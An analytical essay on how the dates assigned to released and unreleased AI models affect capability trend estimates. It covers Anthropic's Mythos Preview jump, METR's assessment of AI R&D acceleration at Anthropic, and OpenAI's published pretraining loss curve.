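A fair comparison needs an internal availability date for each of the eight models on the line, defined the same way. For Mythos Preview, the date marks the start of widespread use by staff. An earlier model's date might instead mark when a small research team first tried a checkpoint, which could be weeks before widespread use. The comparison also needs a score for the version staff had on that date. Pairing the final snapshot's score with 24 February would count up to six weeks of post-training that Anthropic had not yet done. Training completion dates would be better than internal availability dates because Anthropic scored the finished models.

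### How good is the score?

Mythos Preview's score is uncertain whichever date is used. Anthropic acknowledges that most of its benchmarks are below the model's level, so few of them help measure its capability. It also says that a different but reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the score, and calls this its greatest uncertainty. In June it gave a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8 around the score of 158.9. That interval corresponds to a lead of 2.7 to 8.6 months around the estimate of 5.1 months, a wider range than the three dates produce. The interval comes from refitting the index on random subsets of the same benchmarks, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the whole collection favours Anthropic's models.

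Recalculation also changes the scores. Mythos 5's score fell from 161.3 in June to 159.5 in September, a drop equal to about seven weeks of progress at the old pace.

Some people suspected that the jump was an artefact of Anthropic's index. Todd reported an outside estimate that put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch's scale, roughly on Epoch's trend. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, while high scores on Epoch's depend more on mathematics. A reader of Todd's article then pointed out that the technology writer Ramez Naam had made the estimate by converting Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale. Since it wasn't a separate measurement, it can't show that the two indexes disagree about the model.

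The conversion changed the line of comparison. Naam's estimate compares Mythos Preview with the whole industry, which Anthropic had been behind. The line that Epoch fitted in September stood at about 157.1 on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which scored 155.0 and was therefore two months behind. The line stood at about 159.5 on 7 April, so a score of 161 is a little over a month ahead. On Epoch's scale, Anthropic therefore made five months of progress in two. "On trend" is accurate for the industry, but the gain was unusual for Anthropic.

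Todd had also heard that Anthropic set its scale by giving 130 points to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would make the 161 slightly too high. Anthropic anchored later charts to the June 2024 version, as Epoch does. This sort of mistake shifts or stretches all the scores and the trend line together, so it doesn't change how many months ahead of trend Mythos Preview is on Anthropic's own chart. It matters only when someone compares the converted score with Epoch's line.

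Mythos Preview was also well ahead of trend on Epoch's index of hacking skills, which is separate from Anthropic's index, although the model stood out most in hacking. Fable 5 later ranked first on Epoch's general index. The jump is therefore unlikely to be entirely an artefact, though the choice of benchmarks could easily account for a month or two of it.

An error in the date could not by itself explain the jump. If the score is right, Mythos Preview would fall on Anthropic's old trend line only with a date around 10 September, 156 days after the announcement. Anthropic had released better models by then.

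### A higher line at the old slope

If the jump is mostly real, it could be the start of a faster pace or a single step up. The first evidence came nine days after the announcement, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged the new model did not match Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was ahead of Opus 4.6 by about as much as the old trend predicted.

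Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 are useful to compare because they were announced only nine days apart. At the old pace, nine days are worth only a third of a point, so the gap between the models hardly depends on their announcement dates. On the figures in the Opus 4.7 card, Mythos Preview was about 4.5 points better, or nearly four months of progress at that pace. When Anthropic later scored both on a smaller set of 11 benchmarks, the difference was 4.2 points. Opus 4.8, the next Opus model, also stayed on the old trend line.

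The obvious difference between Mythos Preview and the Opus models is size. Todd notes that it costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it is about five times larger. A lab can make that sort of leap in training once, bringing forward progress that would otherwise have come later, but it can't do so every two months. Todd thought this and luck were the most likely explanations for the jump. Mowshowitz likewise attributes the lead to the model's ability to use its extra size.

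Anthropic instead attributes the rise to human researchers. It says they made the advances it can identify, without much help from AI, and that it confirmed this by interviewing them, but it concedes that it can't show outsiders the details. It also points out that any AI contribution to the rise up to Mythos Preview would have to come from earlier models, so any contribution by Mythos Preview itself would appear only in its successors.

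Mythos 5 came 63 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points higher in Anthropic's results. That is 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old slope. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, puts the newer Mythos model 2.5 points above Mythos 5 after another 84 days. The two gains total 4.9 points in 147 days, or 12 points a year. The table compares this total with what each slope would have produced over the same period.

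| Slope, points a year | Gain expected from 7 April to 1 September |
|---|---|
| 13.6, the line up to Opus 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 28.8, Anthropic's later slope with a break at Opus 4.5 | 11.6 |
| 67.4, Anthropic's later slope with a break at Opus 4.6 | 27.1 |
| Observed | 4.9 |

Anthropic likewise concludes from its recent models that Mythos Preview shifted the whole trend line upward once and did not permanently speed up progress.

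Dating could hide a faster pace among these later models only if Anthropic held Mythos 5.1 much longer before releasing it than it held Mythos Preview before announcing it. The two would then have been built closer together than the chart suggests. But the training data for Mythos 5.1 ends in June 2026, so any version trained on that data came at least 97 days after staff first used Mythos Preview. Even over 97 days, 4.9 points amount to 18 a year, about a third faster than the old line and far below 28.8.

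The scores are less certain than the dates. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, which includes the score of just under 169 that the model would have had at the 28.8-point pace. The 4.9-point total also combines two sets of scores that Anthropic calculated three months apart.

Opus 5, released in the summer, scored 162.1, level with Mythos 5, and was the first Opus model to land above the old trend. If Mythos Preview's lead had come only from being a larger class of model, the next Opus should have stayed on the trend line, as Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had. Either Anthropic made Opus 5 larger than its predecessors, or it found a way to bring some of the gain to a cheaper model. Anthropic does not count this as a further change of slope, but says the evidence is inconclusive.

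Up to September, Claude models fit a single step of roughly five months much better than a lasting change of pace, under any plausible choice of dates. METR's November assessment that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is harder to reconcile with a single step, but METR also drew on newer models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites that assessment and rejects Anthropic's judgement that its latest model does not cross the company's risk threshold for automated research.

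## Unreleased models, from the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad to METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the general public, but it published the model's benchmark scores and the date its staff first used it. Outsiders know far less about most unreleased models. They know of some only because a lab announced one striking result, and of a few others from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which gives scores and rough dates but does not identify the models.

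### A medal and a proof

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. The model solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limits. OpenAI did not release it, and said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for many months.

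Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. On 1 August it released a faster version of its system to subscribers. In Google's own tests, that version reached only bronze level on the same problems. Only a small group of mathematicians got the gold-medal version. Dating the gold-medal score to August would therefore repeat the mistake people made with o3.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among $n$ points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than $n$: for any $\varepsilon > 0$, it would stay below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ was large enough. The model proved that some arrangements exceed that limit. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Checking takes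 time, so the model may have found the proof well before the public heard of it.

Epoch AI and METR both chart record-setting releases by default, so neither OpenAI model can appear on those charts. METR's regular capability updates, such as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also cover public models.

These two models would be hard to place even on a chart that accepted unreleased models. A single proof provides neither the benchmark results needed for an ECI score nor the range of tasks needed for a time horizon. The unit distance conjecture stood for 80 years, but nobody can infer from that how long a mathematician would need to disprove it.

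### A doubling time from six problems

Some people have tried to put the Olympiad result on a trend line anyway. In an online debate about AI forecasts in late 2025, one participant argued that METR's seven-month doubling time was too long. The gold medal, which had surprised many people, was to be expected, they argued, if the time horizon doubled every 3.45 months, or about 105 days. At that rate, the horizon would reach roughly three days by December 2026. Another participant expected a doubling time of about five and a half months.

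The first participant anticipated the objection that OpenAI had been lucky, and replied that Google had won gold too. Google's result is weaker evidence against luck than it seems, because both systems faced the same six problems and failed the same one, so both labs would have benefited if the 2025 problems happened to suit AI.

The argument also needs a date and a time horizon. The only public date for OpenAI's model is its announcement date, whereas METR's trend uses release dates. Nobody measured the model's horizon, so it has to be estimated from the contest rules. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems.

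That allows an hour and a half per problem, which was already o3's horizon in April. Counting a whole session as one task gives 4.5 hours. A third method uses the success rate: the model solved 83% of problems that allow 90 minutes each, so its horizon for 50% success should be longer than 90 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizons for 80% success are about a fifth as long as their horizons for 50% success. Fitting a success curve with that ratio to the Olympiad result gives a 50% horizon of nearly 10 hours.

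The table shows the doubling time since o3's release for each method. The last column is calculated as if OpenAI had released the model five months after announcing it.

| Basis for the horizon | Horizon | Doubling time, dated by announcement | Doubling time, dated five months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed per problem | 1.5 hours | no growth | no growth |
| One session as a single task | 4.5 hours | 59 days | 156 days |
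| Five of six problems solved | about 10 hours | 35 days | 92 days |

These figures are compatible with a doubling time of 105 days, but also with almost any other. The choice of horizon matters even more than the date, because going from 1.5 hours to 10 takes 2.7 doublings, or more than nine months at the proposed rate. The comparison is also between mathematical proofs and o3's score on software tasks, and six problems are too few for a reliable success rate.

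The proposed rate, a doubling every 105 days, has fit later evidence well. Starting from METR's revised score for o3, it predicts a horizon of about 21 hours on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is well inside METR's interval for the model, while a seven-month doubling time predicts 6.5 hours, below the interval's lower end of 8.5 hours. METR's tests are much better evidence for the faster rate than the medal is.

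### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, put several unreleased models on a chart with public ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

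Anthropic also gave METR benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage of the assessment that Mowshowitz quotes. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic therefore presumably produced the scores itself.

METR's conclusion that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before rests partly on the AECI. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports a fit in which the AECI rose by about 15 points a year until 7 October 2025 and by 29 points a year after that. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

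Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other labs do. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but says that other factors probably played a part in late 2025.

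Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and its stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and a table of predicted scores for coming models. METR was free to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

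METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because that evidence is redacted, the AECI chart is the main part of the case that outsiders can examine, although METR did not consider it the strongest.

### Four numbered and unnumbered models

METR's appendix lists four unreleased models. The table gives the dates 新智元 reports for the end of their training and what is known about each model's place on the chart.

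| Model | Training finished | On METR's chart |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased 2022 | 2022 | Older than the period METR uses for comparison |
| Model 2 | July 2026 | Same date as a public model |
| Model 3 | August–September 2026 | An early version has the same date as a public model |
| Model 4 | September–October 2026 | Highest score, at 178.6 |

These are training completion dates, but only to the nearest month or two. The range for Model 4 covers 61 days. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would gain almost 5 points in that time, more than the 4.1-point gap between Model 4 and Opus 5.5, the best public model in METR's data. METR could see Anthropic's records and may have used exact dates in its own fit, but an outsider with only the months could not tell whether Model 4 was ahead of the new trend.

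Its score is uncertain too. Model 4 got more than half the answers right on all 15 benchmarks it took, so they are becoming too easy to measure it well. METR found that three of the benchmarks contained broken questions or a few extremely hard ones. Leaving those three out raised the score by 1.1 points, equal to two weeks of progress at the new pace.

### The charts that dprkay redrew

The LessWrong user dprkay worried that METR's trend lines pushed readers towards one interpretation, and had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart in several ways. The first version removed the lines, which made it easier to see that Model 2 has the same date as one public model and the early version of Model 3 has the same date as another.

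dprkay takes this to mean that the models in each pair are different checkpoints built on the same base model. Their scores differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. At 29 points a year, that equals about three weeks of progress:

$$365 \times \frac{1.6}{29} \approx 20 \quad\text{to}\quad 365 \times \frac{1.7}{29} \approx 21 \text{ days}$$

At the earlier pace of 15 points a year, the same gap would equal about six weeks. Either way, these two internal models were not far from what the public could use. If dprkay is right that the models in each pair share a base model, the gap comes from post-training or from differences in how Anthropic tested them.

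Another of dprkay's charts includes only public models, which changes the fit. Mowshowitz says one could argue from the public models alone that Anthropic took a single step up with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. The newer internal models are evidence against that view. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, to 1.9 times in METR's estimate.

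Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and said that the acceleration is visible only with the internal models. That overstates their importance, because a ratio of 1.7 is already a large acceleration and nostalgebraist finds Anthropic's late-2025 break in ordinary ECI scores. The internal models matter more for deciding whether the faster pace has lasted.

dprkay also fitted separate lines to model families. The Opus line rises by 34.8 points a year and the Mythos line by 27 to 29. Both can't continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the Mythos ones. dprkay suspects that Opus is catching up because Anthropic can now use Mythos models to train it, though this seems only a partial explanation. A single line through both families would mix that catching up with progress at the frontier.

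dprkay's current guess is that Anthropic was progressing at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that pace only recently. But dprkay also allows that the whole pattern could be noise, since the error bars are large.

### Release dates and training dates on one chart

Adding internal models reduces the selection by release, because the models a lab is holding back would otherwise be missing from the top right of the chart. The benefit depends on giving every model the same kind of date. If a chart dates public models by release and internal ones by the end of training, the lag between the end of training and the plotted date falls to zero at the right-hand edge. This makes the line steeper for the same reason that a real cut in release lags would. The next table shows the effect over the 12 months after October 2025, assuming the period starts with a public model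 and ends with an internal one.

| Release lag of the public models | Real pace after October 2025, points a year | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 1.9 |
| 1 month | 26.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 months | 24.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 23.2 | 1.5 |

A two-month lag would be enough to explain the whole increase from 1.7 to 1.9. This estimate somewhat exaggerates the effect, because a line fitted to many models doesn't depend only on the first and last. The rest of the acceleration is much harder to explain by dating, because steady progress would produce a ratio of 1.9 only if Anthropic had cut its lag by about 11 months within a year.

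Whether Anthropic made a single jump or began a lasting acceleration is more sensitive to the dates used. METR compared the two patterns by fitting each to models up to Mythos 5 and predicting the scores of four later models (Models 2, 3 and 4, and Opus 5.5). Lasting acceleration predicted the scores better in 81% of METR's resamples, according to 新智元. Its error was 1.9 points, compared with 3.9 for a single jump.

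If METR had dated the earlier models by release, a fair test would shift the three internal models later, to when Anthropic might have released them. Each month of delay raises the single-step line's prediction by 1.25 points. If that line had predicted scores that were too low, a two-month delay would cut its error from 3.9 points to 1.4. The accelerating line would rise by 4.8 points over the same two months and end up at least 2.9 points too high, so the single-step line would predict the internal models better.

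The shared dates suggest that METR at least partly avoided this problem. An internal checkpoint is unlikely to finish training on the day a related model comes out, and two such coincidences are even less likely. METR probably either dated both models in each pair by the end of their shared pretraining run or gave the internal checkpoint the public model's date. Either method dates the two models consistently. But Model 4 has no public counterpart, and as the last and highest point it strongly affects the slope.

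Three weeks later, METR treated an OpenAI model more cautiously. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plot OpenAI's unreleased model but leave it out when fitting the trend line. Readers can still see whether the model continues the trend, and any error in its date can't change the slope.

### What a ratio of two would mean

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concludes from the public version that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

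Cotra then estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, that progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so Cotra assumes that their work must speed up by the square of that figure, or roughly 6 to 9 times, and widens the range to 4 to 9 to allow for uncertainty. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find brings the estimate to about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report informally.

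Squaring makes the estimate sensitive to dating errors. If the overall ratio were 1.7, the same arithmetic would mean that algorithmic progress was about 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast and researchers about 4 to 6 times as fast, before the final allowance. A two-month difference in lag could therefore reduce the estimated help from AI by about a third.

Dates also matter for deciding when Anthropic crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's position as of 15 July. METR agrees that the models of that date posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This judgement depends on when models became available internally, because it concerns what Anthropic's researchers were using on that day.

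### When is a checkpoint finished?

An internal model may lack the natural end point that a released model has when the lab freezes a version and sells it. The lab could date the internal model by the end of pretraining, by the day it saved the tested checkpoint, or by the day staff could first use any version.

The simplest rule would be to date each score by the day Anthropic saved the tested checkpoint. Each model in dprkay's pairs would then have its own date. If the better checkpoint in a pair came three weeks after the other, both would lie on a line rising by 29 points a year. If Anthropic saved both in the same week, the gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points between them would reflect different training methods or test settings.

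A three-week error has little effect on a one-year trend. If it affected only the last point, it would change a slope of 29 points a year to between 27 and 31. The same error could distort a comparison between neighbouring models much more, as the choice of date did for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

Several checkpoints from one pretraining run also aren't independent evidence. If the base model was unusually good, every checkpoint built on it will tend to score well. Counting each as a separate model gives that run extra weight and makes the trend look more certain than it is. An analyst could keep one checkpoint per base model, or resample related checkpoints as a group.

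A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows how much code the company's employees contribute, and marks Mythos Preview twice, when staff got access and when it was announced. Marking two dates works well for events on a timeline, but not for a fitted trend, where each score needs a single date.

### A November model and a September date

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published more of the company's internal scores on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts include three internal models, with AECI scores of 175.8 (August 2026), 181.8 (September 2026) and 186.3 (November 2026). The November model is the strongest that Anthropic's staff use.

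The September model may be METR's Model 4. Its score is 3.2 points higher than the score METR gave Model 4, but Opus 5.5, which was already public, also rose 2.9 points between the two sets of results. Most of the difference could therefore come from recalculating the index.

The best public model on the chart is Fable 5.2, with 179.4 points. 机器之心 places it in September, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced it on 9 November. The September date may be an error in the Chinese article, or Anthropic may date its models by when it froze them. The second explanation would also account for why Claude 3 Opus appears in February 2024, before its announcement.

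The apparent jump from Fable 5.2 to the November model depends heavily on which date is used for Fable 5.2. If both models' internal dates fall in the middle of their months, Anthropic gained 6.9 points in 61 days, or 41 points a year. Dating Fable 5.2 by its release leaves six days for the same gain, or 420 points a year, which is meaningless because it compares a release date with an internal one. Against a line that starts at Fable 5.2 and rises by 29 points a year, the November model is less than one month ahead if Fable 5.2 is dated internally and 2.7 months ahead if it is dated by release.

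Comparing the three internal models only with one another avoids mixing different kinds of dates. Their scores rose 10.5 points between August and November, an interval of 62 to 121 days depending on the exact dates, so the pace was between 32 and 62 points a year. Even the lowest figure is slightly above METR's 29, but three models are a small sample, and METR's figure comes from an earlier calculation of the index.

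Recalculating scores can change the apparent pace of progress as much as changing dates can. In September, Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 2.5 points above Mythos 5. The December chart shows a gap of 4.7 points between Fable 5.1 (174.6) and Fable 5 (169.9), which are the same underlying models as Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5. Over the 84 days between releases, this raises the rate of gain from 11 points a year to 20. The December scores therefore give much weaker support than the September scores for a single jump followed by a return to the old pace.

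## OpenAI's pretraining loss curve and the break of February 2026

Kaplan's December post was a reply to one by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026) gave the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which labs rarely disclose. He accepts that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. As Kaplan summarises the proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

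OpenAI's pretraining loss seems to have started falling about seven times faster in February 2026. This acceleration is far larger than any Epoch or METR has found in capability scores, and much of it depends on how the chart treats models that share a base model.

### Thirteen models and a bent line

OpenAI measured 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values:

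| | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 |
| The range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 |

These losses are low because code is repetitive. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments of text, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing among 2.1.

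Two days later, Cotra and Denain fitted a bent line to the data. On this line, loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. It falls by about 0.09 in the four years before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it.

Nearly all of the earlier fall in loss came in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, scored little better. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. It was much lower by GPT-6.2, and lower still in an unreleased internal OpenAI model.

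Loss also fell quickly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, though the rate depends on which dates are used. By METR's release dates, it fell by 0.08 in 364 days, or 0.08 a year. The models finished training only about 190 days apart, which gives 0.15 a year, with a range from 0.12 to 0.21 because OpenAI's dates are vague. This second rate is about the same as the pace after February 2026. GPT-3.5's pretraining may have ended somewhat before the "early 2022" date OpenAI gives for its training, which would lower the rate. Even so, the recent pace may not be new for OpenAI, and the long flat stretch between the two fast periods is at least as unusual.

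### One base model under many releases

OpenAI's data shows the loss of the base model, which post-training doesn't change. A lab can therefore release several products built on the same base model over a year or two, each better than the last but all with the same pretraining loss.

AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes most of OpenAI's models as modifications of one another, in a family tree that the company keeps secret. It lists only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as recent base models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. A chart of loss by release date shows no progress between the two models, whether or not OpenAI's pretraining methods were improving in those months.

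Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says the horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart shows the "release or evaluation date". The evaluation date presumably applies to the internal model, which has no release date.

A made-up lab shows what this can do to a trend. Suppose its pretraining methods improve steadily, so that the loss it could reach falls by 0.06 a year. It trains one base model, builds every release on it for 2.25 years, and then switches to a new base trained with its latest methods. The new base appears as a sudden drop of

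$$0.06 \times 2.25 = 0.135$$

| Month | Loss the lab could reach | Loss on the release-dated chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 9 | 0.855 | 0.900 |
| 18 | 0.810 | 0.900 |
| 24 | 0.780 | 0.900 |
| 27 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| 33 | 0.735 | 0.765 |

If the lab releases a model every three months, the drop between months 24 and 27 looks like a rate of 0.54 a year, nine times the true rate.

The last three of the 12 releases from month 0 to month 33 use the new base. The bent line that best fits all 12 is flat until month 21 and then falls by 0.162 a year. It easily beats a straight line on both AIC and BIC. So a lab improving at a steady 0.06 a year can produce a flat line followed by a slope slightly steeper than the one METR found at OpenAI. The fitted break also comes six months before the new base.

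A straight line through the same 12 points falls by 0.051 a year, close to the true rate. Plotting each base model once, at the end of its pretraining, gives a fall of exactly 0.06 a year. The bent line is wrong because it counts nine releases built on one base model as nine separate measurements of the lab's pretraining progress.

### Too many drops for one new base

In the example, loss goes flat again after the drop because several releases are built on the new base model. OpenAI's loss kept falling after it improved with GPT-5.3. It was much lower by GPT-6.2 and lower again in the internal model, so one long-delayed change of base model can't explain the whole decline.

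If progress were steady, several new bases in quick succession would not explain the break either. The first would bring all the accumulated improvement, and each later one would add only what the lab had learned since the previous one. At 0.06 a year, two bases that finish pretraining seven months apart should differ by about 0.035, but METR's line falls by about 0.09 between the releases of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6.2 in mid-November.

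If progress was steady, the base models of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 must have finished pretraining almost 18 months apart, and the gap between pretraining and release must have been nearly 11 months longer for GPT-5.5. OpenAI would then have had GPT-5.5's base by about May 2025, but would still have released GPT-5.2 that December with a much weaker one.

OpenAI already had a base model of that quality when it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4.5 has about the same loss as GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, and OpenAI's next releases had higher losses. On loss alone, GPT-5.5 returned to a level that OpenAI had reached 14 months earlier.

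This changes the trend considerably. METR's fit for the years before the break uses released models whether or not they improved on earlier ones. Epoch's usual method would keep only the record-holders, which would exclude GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The next table estimates the pace on that basis. It assumes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 lie on METR's line and that GPT-6.2's loss is about 0.76, which is a guess.

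| Step between record-holders | Fall in loss | Time between releases | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.08 | 1.0 years | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | about 0.06 | 2.0 years | about 0.03 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 | about 0.09 | 1.7 years | about 0.05 |

The last step is less than twice as fast as the one before it, and slower than the first. These numbers are rough, but the errors would have to be very large for the true acceleration to be sevenfold.

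The averages don't show when the progress happened, though. If the losses are roughly right, all of the progress in the last row came after April 2026. OpenAI spent more than a year releasing models with a higher loss than GPT-4.5's, then beat that loss by a wide margin within seven months. GPT-5.5 may also have been much cheaper to run than GPT-4.5, and a loss curve doesn't show progress in reaching the same loss at lower cost.

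The internal model, which METR excludes from its fit, is even harder to place. Its date may be the day OpenAI evaluated it, whereas the date for GPT-6.2 is its release date.

### Two years of research in one model

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break is real but can be explained without faster research. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements, then used all of them together in a model code-named Spud around March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had far more computing power by then than its earlier training runs had used, so it could quickly follow Spud with larger models.

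gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for omitting it. The sizes fit well. Two years of improvement at 0.06 a year is 0.12, about as much as METR's line falls between February and November 2026.

The explanation has the same form as the made-up lab's, but in that case moving each point to the end of pretraining and plotting each base model once removes the break. If gw is right, the same changes would not remove OpenAI's break, because OpenAI trained few better base models for years and then several within months. On that account, the research behind the models stayed steady, but no date on a model shows when its developers discovered the methods they used.

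gw's own timing supports a real change. gw infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2, or an internal model built on the same base, produced one of the company's big mathematical results, and so puts 5 to 6 months between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at 3 to 4 months, so there was time for one or more. METR's line falls by 0.065 to 0.08 in such a period, against 0.025 to 0.03 for steady progress at 0.06 a year. A difference in release lags can't account for that gap, because gw's interval is not based on release dates.

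As gw points out, Spud's date also seems to match METR's break, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's chart uses release dates, and a bent line fitted to a sudden drop tends to bend before the drop, by six months in the example above. A February break is therefore compatible with a new base model released in the spring or even the summer.

gw's account and a lasting acceleration lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was using up a backlog, its loss should soon fall more slowly. The table shows how long it would take to get from 0.76 to the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities.

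| Pace of the fall | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year, METR's slope before the break | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.06 a year, the made-up lab's pace | 1 year | 1.3 years |
| 0.156 a year, METR's slope after the break | 4.6 months | 6.2 months |

OpenAI's internal model may already have covered part of that distance. Pachocki thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

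If there were a limit on loss, a lab could cross it months before a chart dated by release showed the crossing. GPT-4, for example, reached its final loss seven months before its release.

### Tokens, code and a small test set

Some of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured loss. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into the tokens a model reads, changed from cl100k in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to o200k in GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for this change.

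Log-perplexity is an average per token, so cutting the same text into fewer and longer tokens raises it. If two models predict a text equally well overall, their losses are related by

$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{old}} \times \frac{N_{\text{old}}}{N_{\text{new}}}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the text. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer tokens. If it produced 5% fewer on OpenAI's code, it would hide an improvement of about 0.045 between GPT-4 and its successors. That is half of the whole fall on METR's line before the break. Correcting for it would make the earlier slope steeper and the acceleration smaller.

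It would not remove the fall in 2026, which came long after GPT-4o. A tokenizer change could have produced the same fall only if OpenAI had switched again, to a tokenizer that split the same code into about 15% more tokens, and there is no sign that it did.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries more generally that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out text. A small sample affects comparisons between models less than the loss values themselves, because every model is tested on the same code, and unusually easy code would lower the loss for all of them.

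It would be a more serious problem if the newer models had become especially good at this kind of code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one thing labs adjust to improve results. A lab that raised that share in 2026 would lower its loss on a code test by more than its loss on other text. OpenAI could check this by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

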